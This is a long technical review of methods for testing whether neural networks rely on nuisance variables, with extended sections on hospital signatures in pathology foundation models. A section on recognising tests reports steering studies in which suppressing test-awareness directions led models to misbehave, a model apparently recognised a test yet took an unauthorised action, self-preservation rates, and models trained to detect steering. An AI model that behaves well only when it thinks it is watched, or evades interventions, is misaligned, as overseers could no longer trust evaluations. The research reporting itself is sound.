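| Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Groups mentioned | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

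Average accuracy fell because the nuisance had helped predict the correct label in most cases. The features before the last layer are identical in both versions of each network, so a probe for the background would score the same on both and could not show that one version relies on the background much more than the other.

By contrast, LEACE sharply lowered worst-group accuracy in Pont and Garth's tests on similar bird photographs. The networks differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that changing the weights can be safer than editing the features.

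Retraining the last layer has limits. Networks trained on photographs often rely more on texture than on shape. On images where the two conflict, retraining the last layer raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on images without the usual textures raised it to 81.4%. A network can also fail to learn the useful feature at all. When a simple digit predicted the label perfectly in training, retraining the last layer could not reliably recover the harder distinction between cars and trucks.

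In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining to medical data. They found that it could raise worst-group accuracy, but the network remained susceptible to spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a more favourable follow-up study, in which features from ordinary training were about as good as those from specialised methods.

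### Changing the input

The most direct test of reliance is to run the network on pairs of inputs that differ only in the nuisance variable. The share of pairs with different predictions estimates how far the network is from counterfactual invariance. For brain scans, travelling subjects, who are scanned at several sites, provide such pairs, but in most fields researchers have to create them by editing inputs.

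Edits can be unrealistic. Kirichenko and colleagues tested networks on images with a digit in the top half and a second object in the bottom half. They removed the digit by making the top half black, but they point out that a black rectangle may look more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels. The network could therefore still be relying on the top half.

An edit can also change too little. Networks trained to detect pneumonia can identify a hospital from the metal markers on its radiographs. Covering the markers would leave every other trace of the hospital in place, so the network might still rely on the hospital even if its diagnosis didn't change.

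A control edit helps with the first problem. If moving a bird from one picture of land to another changes the prediction as often as moving it from land to water, the network is probably reacting to the editing. The second problem is harder because nobody has a complete list of the ways a hospital affects a scan.

### Accuracy in the worst group

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires test data labelled for both the task and the nuisance variable, but no edited inputs. If a network relies on the background to classify birds, its errors should be concentrated among birds on a background that is unusual for their class.

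Accuracy on the rarest groups is usually estimated from few images, so the estimates are imprecise. With 56 images and a true accuracy of 75%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. The lowest of several such estimates also tends to be below the network's true worst-group accuracy.

A gap between groups can have other causes. In Glocker and colleagues' study, the disease detector wrongly labelled 23% of Black patients as having no finding, against a target of 20%. This gap disappeared when the researchers resampled the test set to balance race, age and disease rates. But the detector still found 72% of cases of fluid around the lungs among Black patients, compared with 78% among White patients.

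*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes checking whether gaps between groups grow as a network encodes the attribute more strongly. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* also links encoding to such gaps, in radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology. But Kim and colleagues measured networks' reliance on race by how much AUROC fell when they removed the linear trace of race, and found no link between reliance and the gaps between racial groups. The network with the smallest fall had one of the largest gaps (0.083), while a network tied for the largest fall had the smallest gap (0.056). All the falls were 0.002 or less, so race as a linear feature can't explain gaps of that size. Kim and colleagues attribute the gaps to different rates of disease in the groups.

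The test also covers only nuisances that somebody has labelled. A network could do equally well on every background and still fail on photographs from a particular camera. Deep feature reweighting has the same weakness because its balanced set requires nuisance labels. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a later version that avoids the need for these labels by giving more weight to held-out examples that the network gets wrong. It can help with an unlabelled nuisance only if relying on that nuisance causes errors in the held-out data.

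### Removing a feature and measuring again

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested reliance by removing a variable from a network's features:

1. Remove S from the features with iterative nullspace projection.
2. Pass the edited features through the rest of the network and measure its performance on the original task.
3. Repeat the test with the same number of randomly chosen directions. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes this control.

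A drop in performance after removing a variable is evidence of reliance only if it is larger than the drop from removing the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues applied this test to properties such as part of speech in the language model BERT. They found no correlation between how well a probe could recover a property and how much removing it harmed BERT's word predictions.

Removing random directions is a weak control for confounded variables. In a network with 768 features, a random direction captures on average 1/768 (0.13%) of the squared length of the disease direction. The direction that best predicts the hospital may overlap with the disease direction much more, because one hospital has more sick patients. Removing the hospital direction can therefore do more damage than removing random ones, even if the network never used the hospital. Kumar and colleagues saw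 this kind of damage in classifiers that had not used the removed attribute.

The largest drop Kim and colleagues found came from removing heart failure, and it may partly reflect such overlap. Heart failure often causes an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, both of which were among the findings. Across all 24 attributes, how strongly an attribute was associated with a finding explained about half the variation in the drops. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the drops as associations, not proof that the classifiers used heart failure itself.

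Their evidence about sex is stronger, because removing its linear trace changed almost nothing. But a neural network could still predict sex from the edited features with an AUROC of 0.97, so they also tried a nonlinear removal method, with a random-direction control, on five attributes. Removing sex or race again had the smallest effects, about a fifth of the effect of removing heart failure.

Removing a feature that encodes a nuisance variable can make a classifier depend on that variable. Suppose one feature equals the bird signal plus half the background signal, and a second equals the background signal. A classifier can cancel the background by subtracting half the second feature from the first. If a researcher sets the second feature to zero, the classifier's score starts to vary with the background. The resulting errors would look like evidence that the classifier had relied on the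 background before the removal.

### Swapping activations between inputs

A researcher can avoid deleting anything by replacing some of a network's internal values (its activations) with values from another input. The steps are:

1. Choose two scans with the same diagnosis from different hospitals, A and B.
2. Run both through the network and save the activations at one layer.
3. Run the scan from A again, but replace some of its activations with those from B.
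4. Check whether the diagnosis score moves towards the score for B.

Swapping activations between two scans from the same hospital shows how much the score changes even when the hospital is the same. Each swapped value is realistic on its own, but combining them with the rest of the receiving scan's activations may produce a state that no real scan would cause.

The result of a swap depends on which direction is swapped. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared several directions in the language model Llama-2-7B. Changing the activations along the direction found by an ordinary least-squares probe left an error of 13.7, the same as making no change. A probe with a penalty on large weights reduced the error to 7.1, and a method that searches for a direction by testing interventions reduced it to 6.4. The least-squares probe had partly memorised its training data, but this may not fully explain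 its failure. In a smaller test with simulated data, it was more accurate than the penalised probe on new cases and still had no effect when used to intervene.

Changing activations along a probe's direction can have no effect on a network's output even when the network uses the variable the probe predicts. Suppose that variable is S and two activations are S + N and N, where N is unrelated to S. Their difference equals S, so it makes a perfect probe. If the next layer uses only their sum, S + 2N, it depends on S. But adding 1 to the first activation and subtracting 1 from the second changes the probe's output by 2 and leaves the sum unchanged.

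Vision-language models show the same inconsistency. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that probes were informative in both Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Intervening along one direction at an early layer of Chameleon-7B had an effect of 33 percentage points, but in BAGEL, intervening along one direction or sixteen did not produce the targeted effect.

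### Other routes through the network

An intervention at one layer can also fail to reveal that a network relies on a variable, because the variable reaches the output by another route. Suppose two activations each equal S, which is 0 or 1, and the output is the larger of the two. The output depends entirely on S, but setting one activation to 0 doesn't change it, because the other still equals S. Setting both to 0 reveals the dependence, because the output is then 0 even when S is 1.

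Swapping one activation would reveal this dependence in only one direction. If the original input has S = 0, replacing one activation with 1 changes the output from 0 to 1. If the original input has S = 1, replacing one activation with 0 has no effect. Researchers should therefore swap in both directions and test groups of activations together.

In many networks, information about a nuisance variable can bypass the layer where it was erased. Erasing the variable from a language model's activations for the last word of a prompt leaves the activations for earlier words unchanged, and later layers can copy the information from them. Image networks often have connections that skip layers, which can carry the information past the edited layer. Even without a bypass, later layers can make a remaining nonlinear trace linearly readable again, which is why concept scrubbing erases the variable at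 every layer.

Removing S from one layer is enough only if everything that affects the output passes through that layer and the removal is complete. The features just before the last layer of an ordinary image classifier meet the first condition, so if they are fully independent of S, the diagnosis must be too. LEACE guarantees only that these features have the same mean at every hospital, so the share of patients diagnosed could still differ between hospitals.

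### Experiments with sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can often describe what a feature responds to and can remove it by subtracting its contribution. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used 16,384 of these features to study a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They had instructed the model to answer incorrectly when asked whether statements were true or false.

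They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though that is about 20 times as many as expected by chance. They then removed sets of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips did not come from a general breakdown. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from true to false and only 4 changed from false to true.

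The contrast was weaker when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the data and tested them on the other half. The shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. Some difference was expected because they had selected the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. The probe-only features still affected behaviour more than random ones, so the probe was a poor but not useless guide to what the model used.

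Part of the problem was that the probe ranking ignored how active each feature was. Removing a feature that points in the same direction as the probe does little if the feature is rarely active. Choosing features by both alignment and activity raised the share of flipped answers from 6.1% to 17.6%.

### Recognising a test

Whether a conversation is a safety test is another nuisance variable, because developers want a model to behave the same way in tests and in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports an attempt to measure how recognizing a test affects the model's behavior. The model often said that it was being tested, and it almost never misbehaved when it said so.

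The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent test recognition. Ten came from sparse autoencoder features, such as one for fake or suspicious content. The other four were differences between the model's activations on contrasting prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. The researchers then pushed the activations away from each direction while the model responded to scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior.

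| Scenarios | Model said it was being tested | Misbehaved normally | Misbehaved with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 artificial temptations | More than 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the first set of scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but suppressing many of them caused little or no misbehaviour. Ten random features of the same strength reduced mentions of testing by less and never caused misbehaviour. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the artificial scenarios.

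The evidence supports a modest effect, with some reservations. The researchers tuned the strength of suppression to get the largest effect without making the responses incoherent, and they matched the strength of the random features only to that of the autoencoder features. Anthropic also acknowledges that a direction might represent ethical behaviour as well as test recognition, in which case suppressing it would directly cause misbehaviour. Correlated features cause the same problem in amnesic probing.

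*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) replaced the activity of 1,000 neurons in the model QwQ-32B with average values. Test awareness fell from 18.7% to 2.7% on one benchmark, but that experiment had no random-neuron control, so replacing any 1,000 neurons could have had a similar effect.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), steering Qwen3-30B to suppress test awareness lowered its measured rate of self-preservation from 33.2% to 22.4%, but steering it the opposite way also lowered the rate, to 27.0%. When opposite changes have the same effect, the cause may be the disturbance itself or random variation. A model might also detect the intervention. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained models to detect steering, and the best model detected it 95.5% of the time with no false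 alarms, though learning to detect steering did not make the models better at resisting it.

Newer models appear to recognise tests without always changing their behaviour. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected behaviour only modestly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates activations into text. In some transcripts, the translations suggested that the model recognised a test without saying so and behaved well. In others, it apparently recognised the test but still took an unauthorised action. These translations are a kind of probe, so they can't show whether recognising the test caused either behaviour.

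## What happens when batch diagnostics are applied to pathology models?

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. A pathology foundation model is a network pretrained on millions of patches, small squares cut from scans of these slices. It turns each patch into an embedding Z, from which a simple classifier can predict the tissue class Y, such as tumour or normal. Hospitals cut and stain tissue differently and use different scanners, so researchers can apply the genomics diagnostics by treating the hospital S as the batch.

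### How recognisable is the hospital?

*Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on lymph nodes from two Dutch hospitals and on lung tumours from five sources in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public archive. Linear probes, tested on patients they were not trained on, identified the hospital almost perfectly for the lymph nodes. For the lung tumours, they identified the source more than 90% of the time for most models, compared with 20% by guessing.

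Stain normalisation, the usual remedy, recolours every patch to match a common target. It lowered the accuracy of every probe, but for most models the linear probe was still over 97% accurate on the lymph nodes and over 80% accurate on the lung tumours. Probes that compare distances between patches lost more accuracy than linear ones, so recolouring seems to remove the most prominent part of the signature but leave subtler parts.

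The signature is also easy to find with principal component analysis. For two of the four models examined this way, the first ten components identified the hospital almost as well as the full embedding. But other components also contained information about the hospital, so deleting the first few would not remove the signature.

Newer models, which generally perform better on medical tasks, tended to make the hospital easier to identify, but this does not show that they rely on it more. Comparing how strongly the hospital and the tissue class each shape the embedding gives better evidence of that risk.

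### The robustness index

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the robustness index for this comparison. Like kBET and LISI, it counts a patch's nearest neighbours, but it uses the tissue class as well as the hospital:

R = (neighbours of the same class) / (neighbours from the same hospital)

Both counts cover the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch. Suppose a tumour patch from hospital A has these ten neighbours:

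| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 5 | 1 |
| Normal | 3 | 1 |

Six neighbours share its class and eight share its hospital, so R = 6/8 = 0.75. A value below 1 means the hospital shapes the neighbourhood more than the class does.

The five tumour patches from hospital A count on both sides, which pulls the ratio towards 1. With 45 of them instead of five, R would be 46/48 = 0.96, although the conflict between class and hospital would be the same. A later version of the index drops these neighbours, along with those that match in neither respect:

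RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same class from another hospital, and OS is the number with another class from the same hospital. In the example, RI = 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, and the number of nearby tumour patches from A does not affect this value. For the same set of neighbours, RI is above 0.5 exactly when R is above 1.

De Jong and colleagues tested ten foundation models on 2,000 TCGA patches from five organs and five medical centres. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, Phikon 0.84, UNI 0.88, and UNI2-h and Virchow 0.93. Only Virchow2 scored above one, at 1.2.

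The paper describes infinity as the ideal score, but a model that grouped patches perfectly by class and ignored their centre would score about 4 on its dataset, because on average a quarter of a patch's same-class neighbours would come from its own centre by chance.

As with the single-cell mixing scores, embeddings can do well on a batch diagnostic and still contain information about the hospital. A logistic probe on Virchow2's embeddings identified the hospital with 95.7% accuracy and the type of cancer with 78.6%.

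The same study linked individual errors to the hospital a patch came from. The researchers classified each patch by a vote among its neighbours, then examined the neighbours that had voted for the wrong class. If the hospital made no difference, about a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the patch's own hospital for breast and colon cancer, which all five hospitals had supplied. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

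### PathoROB and the rankings in 2026

The later version of the index is part of PathoROB, a public benchmark from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, the company Aignostics and others. It has four datasets with about 100,000 patches, covering 28 tissue classes and 34 medical centres. PathoROB balances classes across centres, so a patch's class gives no information about its centre. This avoids the conflict between marginal and conditional independence that arises when disease rates differ between centres. BIFOLD reports that probes identified the centre with 88% to 98% accuracy across 20 models.

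In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) calculated the index for 20 models on three of the datasets. Camelyon has tumour and normal lymph-node tissue from two hospitals, the TCGA set has four cancers from four centres, and the oesophagus set has six tissue classes from three cohorts. The table shows eight of the models. The last column shows how accurately a nearest-neighbour vote identifies the hospital on Camelyon.

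| Model | Camelyon | TCGA | Oesophagus | Hospital identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 92.7% |
| Virchow2 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 95.7% |
| CONCHv1.5 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 91.3% |
| UNI2-h | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 98.6% |
| Midnight-12k | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 97.7% |
| UNI | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 99.9% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 99.9% |
| Hibou-L | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 100.0% |

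The finding that only one model passes the halfway mark no longer holds. Nine of the 20 models scored above 0.5 on Camelyon, 19 on TCGA and all 20 on the oesophagus set. Part of this is progress, since several of the best models are new. But UNI, UNI2-h and Virchow all scored below the original study's halfway mark of one, and well above the equivalent 0.5 on PathoROB's TCGA patches. These models had not changed, so their higher scores came from the choice of tissue and the size of the neighbourhood. A model that passes the halfway mark on one dataset may therefore not pass it on another.

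*Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) reports that earlier studies found features reflect the hospital and scanner more strongly than the biology. The oesophagus results show that this is not always true. Aignostics has also released its own models, and *Atlas 2* (2026) reports that they are the most robust so far. Because the company helped create PathoROB, it would be useful for other groups to repeat the result.

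### A margin for every patch

The table does not show that the index leaves out any patch with no SO or OS neighbours. Grisi and colleagues followed PathoROB's procedure, which chooses the neighbourhood size that best predicts the tissue class. On Camelyon this gave 11 neighbours, most of which shared both the class and the hospital of the patch. Only 10% to 46% of patches counted towards the score, depending on the model, so the models were scored on different sets of patches.

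Their alternative, the cross-confounder robustness margin (CRoMa), searches outwards from each patch until it has found the five nearest neighbours of each type. If d_SO and d_OS are their average distances, the margin is

(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

If a patch is at distance 0.2 from its SO neighbours (same class, other hospital) and 0.3 from its OS neighbours (other class, same hospital), the margin is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2. A negative margin means that the patch is closer to patches of another class from its own hospital than to patches of its own class from other hospitals.

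On Camelyon, the median margin ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for both Virchow2 and CONCH. The share of patches with a margin of zero or below still differed between those two, at 12.9% for Virchow2 and 22.5% for CONCH. Every model had some patches for which the hospital dominated, which a single pooled score can't show.

The margin adds little for ranking models, though. On Camelyon, its ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the index's ranking and −0.94 with the accuracy of the neighbour-based hospital probe, so that simple probe would have been enough to rank these models. The margin is more useful for finding the patches on which a particular model is likely to fail.

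### When the label follows the hospital

Kömen and colleagues tested whether classifiers would use the hospital signature. They trained linear classifiers to separate tumour from normal patches from the two Dutch hospitals, gradually strengthening the association between class and hospital. At the extreme, every tumour patch in the training data came from one hospital and every normal patch from the other. The test patches had the reverse pairing, so a classifier that recognised only the hospital would be wrong every time.

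With balanced training data, accuracy was above 90%. With complete confounding, it fell below 50%, and for some models below 20%. Newer models such as UNI and Virchow were slightly more robust at intermediate levels of confounding, even though they encoded the hospital more strongly. Stain normalisation helped most when confounding was severe, but accuracy stayed below chance when confounding was complete. The experiment used only 28 slides, so the exact figures could change with other slides.

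Zhang, Wu and colleagues repeated this kind of test with newer models in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) and got similar results. They also tested classifiers on a hospital left out of training, without artificial confounding. In that test, stain normalisation made little difference, and domain-adversarial training generally made the results worse. One possible reason is that their datasets for this test had only two or three hospitals, too few to learn much about how hospitals vary.

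PathoROB's developers also tried correcting models without retraining them. BIFOLD reports that these corrections substantially reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors but did not eliminate it. One such approach applies batch correction, such as ComBat, to the finished embeddings. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that such methods may depend on statistics from the hospital where the model will be used. New scanners pose the same difficulty in brain imaging.

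Batch correction can't help in the extreme case, because class and hospital coincide completely. Any improvement requires information from outside the training data.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, GLMP, gets such knowledge from language. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro describes groups of similar patches, with instructions to ignore colour and brightness. A text encoder then turns the descriptions into embeddings. Classifiers trained on these embeddings stayed almost perfect on Camelyon under complete confounding. GLMP's accuracy fell on lung tumours too, but it was the only method with an AUROC above 0.5.

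These tests used only 56 and 30 slides. GLMP also uses Virchow2's embeddings to group the patches and to decide how far each description applies to a patch, so some of the hospital signature could still remain. Some ordinary pathology models were more accurate than GLMP on lung tumours when the training and test patches came from the same hospitals.

### Training on the same tissue under different scanners

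Matched images provide another source of outside knowledge. The PLISM dataset contains thin sections from one block of 46 human tissues, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. Software has aligned the 91 images, so researchers can compare 16,278 locations across all of them. A section scanned on several machines is the pathology counterpart of a travelling subject. Images of different stains match less closely because they come from neighbouring sections, which contain slightly different cells.

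*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* uses these pairs in a method called SPECTRA:

1. Take a patch from one combination of stain and scanner.
2. Offer the model 900 patches from a second combination, only one of which shows the same location.
3. Adjust a small set of added weights so that the embedding of the matching patch moves closer and those of the others move away.

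All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the model can't use these to find the match and has to use the tissue. The method needs no hospital or disease labels.

In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) also fine-tuned existing models. They raised the average index across ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. They released two of the models but, as of September 2026, had not described the training procedure, so others could not reproduce it. The table shows the average PathoROB index for five models that both studies used.

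| Model | Before | After, Filiot and colleagues | After, SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

SPECTRA used the PathoROB index to decide when to stop training, so the index is no longer an independent test of its models. SPECTRA also tested them on two scanners and three stains held out from training. When the scanner changed, the fine-tuned models picked the correct match from 256 candidates more than 99% of the time, compared with 75% to 98% before fine-tuning. When the stain changed, they were right 88% to 93% of the time, compared with 56% to 83% before fine-tuning. But the tissue locations were the same ones used in training, so these results don't show how well the models handle new tissue.

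Fine-tuning did not noticeably damage the models. The average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose modestly, from 54.9 to 56.6. Filiot and colleagues also report a 43% gain in overall performance, which is based on rankings.

They also found that changing the scanner shifts H-optimus-0's embeddings by a nearly constant amount, the kind of shift that subtracting batch averages would remove. They nevertheless conclude that correcting features after the network has produced them can't go deep enough. Their evidence for this is indirect, because the experiment compares the network before and after fine-tuning but doesn't test a corrected version of the original features.

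Other approaches don't need matched images. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on with heavily altered images and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* (2026) reports that some models performed well in sarcoma diagnosis with new stains and scanners, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied staining.

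### Does a better index mean fewer errors at a new hospital?

Grisi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained classifiers on the embeddings of each of the 20 models while increasing the association between class and hospital, and measured how much of their above-chance accuracy the classifiers lost. They then correlated each model's robustness with how well its classifiers kept their accuracy, both at the training hospitals and at hospitals not used in training.

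| | Camelyon | TCGA | Oesophagus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index, training hospitals | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Index, unseen hospitals | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Margin, training hospitals | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Margin, unseen hospitals | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Both measures predict which models a shortcut will harm most, but they are less accurate at unseen hospitals, where the margin predicts no better than the older index. Each dataset had only two to four unseen hospitals or cohorts.

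These correlations concern lost accuracy, not the number of errors, so a robust model can still be a poor one. In a task with two equally common classes, a model that falls from 95% to 80% accuracy and one that falls from 65% to 60% both lose a third of their above-chance accuracy, but the second ends up making twice as many errors.

The link with overall accuracy looks weaker. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) used the silhouette width to score eight models on how tightly slides from two Spanish hospitals clustered by hospital. (With only two hospitals, the nearest-cluster problem can't arise.) The absolute correlation between this score and the robustness index was 0.89. But the score explained only 35% of the variation in accuracy for one type of classifier and 43% for another, and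 with eight models neither figure is clearly distinguishable from chance. The test slides also came from the same two hospitals as the training slides.

A correlation between models does not show that raising one model's index will reduce its errors. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index does not directly measure robustness on specific tasks, such as predicting survival. Models still need to be tested at new hospitals. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found that accuracy fell systematically as they made the test data less similar to the training data. In their tests, mid-sized models matched or outperformed larger ones, whereas BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data were among the most robust on PathoROB.

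### Differences between patients

All of these measures count hospital differences as a nuisance, but hospitals also see different patients. Kömen and colleagues chose lung tumours with broadly similar clinical records. Even so, 11 of the 38 patients from one source had stage IIIB cancer, compared with three of the 172 from the other four sources. A probe could have identified that source partly from signs of advanced disease. De Jong and colleagues expect such medical differences to make it difficult or impossible to remove hospital information from finished embeddings without introducing bias.

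Balancing tumour and normal patches, as PathoROB does, removes differences in how common each class is but not differences within a class. If one hospital's tumours are more aggressive, they should resemble one another more than tumours from other hospitals. A good model would capture that similarity, which would lower its robustness index.

The choice of classes matters for the same reason. Grisi and colleagues tested four models that produce one embedding for a whole slide, using prostate biopsies from two centres. One model had a positive median margin when the classes were benign and cancerous, but all four medians were negative when the classes were six grades of disease. The two sets of biopsies differed in other ways too, but neighbouring grades look alike, so even a small difference in staining could outweigh the difference between grades.

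Matched tissue can help separate the explanations. SPECTRA was trained on pairs showing the same tissue, so it could learn only from differences in staining and scanning, yet it raised the index of all seven models tested, most of all on Camelyon. Much of the hospital signature in Camelyon therefore probably came from stains and scanners rather than patients. Some of the remainder may also be technical, because hospitals differ in how they preserve tissue before cutting and staining it. PLISM can't be used to measure that effect, because all its sections came from one block of tissue.
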